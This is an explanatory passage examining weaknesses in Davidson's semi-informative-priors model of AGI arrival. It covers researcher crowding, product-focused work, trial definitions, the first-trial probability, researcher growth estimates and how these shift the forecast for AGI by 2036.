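Ten thousand newcomers may achieve much less than ten thousand times what one would, because many will try the same ideas at the same time and some discoveries can only be made after others. The model in Cunningham and colleagues allows for this by letting progress rise less than proportionally with the number of people working at once. Davidson replies that other fields have the same problem. He only compares AI's growth with ordinary growth, so a loss that is the same in both doesn't affect k.

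That reply is right if crowding is equally bad in every field, but crowding could easily be worse in one that grows this fast. Suppose doubling the number of researchers speeds up an ordinary field by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.7, but AI by only 2^0.5, or 1.4. Then k falls by a third, and the central forecast drops from 8 percent to about 6. Davidson also concedes that proportional trials leave out the benefit of spreading research over time. Fifty people working for twenty years can learn from their early results in a way that a thousand people working for one year can't.

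Another worry is that many newcomers build products, and the share of people who do so has probably risen since 2012. A constant share would cancel out like any other constant error, but a rising one does not. If half of all the work since 2012 did nothing to bring AGI closer and all the earlier work counted in full, equal-weight trials since 2012 would fall by half in the central estimate, from 3.3 million to 1.65 million, and proportional trials would fall by a third, from 142 to 94. Effort after 2012 would still have grown quickly, though less quickly than the headcounts suggest.

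The size of a trial doesn't affect the result. This matters because some critics think it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" when AI research doesn't come in separate attempts. If a trial is a month instead of a year, there are twelve times as many failures and future trials, but each trial has about a twelfth of the chance of success, so the result is still 4.2 percent. Davidson used increases of 0.01 percent and found that smaller ones made no difference.

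The guess of 1/300 for the first chance is a more serious problem, and better counts of researchers won't settle it. At 11 percent growth, a first chance of 1/1000 gives 3.3 percent by 2036, and 1/100 gives 13 percent. Both first chances are within the range Davidson considers reasonable, and the gap between their results is larger than the gap between the results for 3 and 21 percent growth.

Epoch AI lists the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success among the method's weaknesses. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many steps were missing. Davidson tried versions in which researchers have to complete several separate tasks. These gave lower probabilities for the early years, but after a few decades their forecasts were within a factor of two of the simple version's.

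Davidson acknowledges that none of his sources directly reports the growth in researchers. In OECD data, the number of papers grew 9 percent a year from 1980 to 2019, but only 3 percent a year in the last ten years of that period. He also calculated from headcounts that growth from 10 people in 1956 to the 22,400 conference authors in Element AI's 2019 report implies 13 percent a year. Starting from niplav's 49 people instead gives 10 percent.

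A small error here barely changes the forecast. If each researcher now writes slightly fewer papers, so that the number of researchers grew by 12 percent a year instead of 11, the forecast rises from 8.0 to 8.4 percent. The error would matter much more if papers per researcher had changed quickly, as may have happened at companies that stopped publishing.

Weighting trials equally also assumes that a researcher-year in 2026 is worth the same as one in 1976. METR (2026) cites self-reported estimates that AI help makes researchers about two to four times as productive, though both figures come with strong cautions in their source reports. Counting the most recent year's work twice would add about 426,000 equal-weight trials to the central estimate but only about nine proportional ones, roughly what a normal recent year adds. Several years of such gains would have a much larger effect.

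People and money tend to go where research is working, so Davidson sees the recent growth as evidence of impressive progress. None of his trial definitions takes that evidence into account. But investors can be wrong, and the expert-systems boom attracted thousands of people to an approach that didn't lead to AGI.

A forecaster who can't decide between calendar years and proportional trials can start by giving each half the weight. At 11 percent growth, proportional trials implied a 35 percent chance of AGI by 2020, compared with 18 percent for calendar years, so the fact that nobody had built AGI by then counts more against proportional trials. In Davidson's calculation, the weight on proportional trials falls from 50 to 44 percent, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9 percent.
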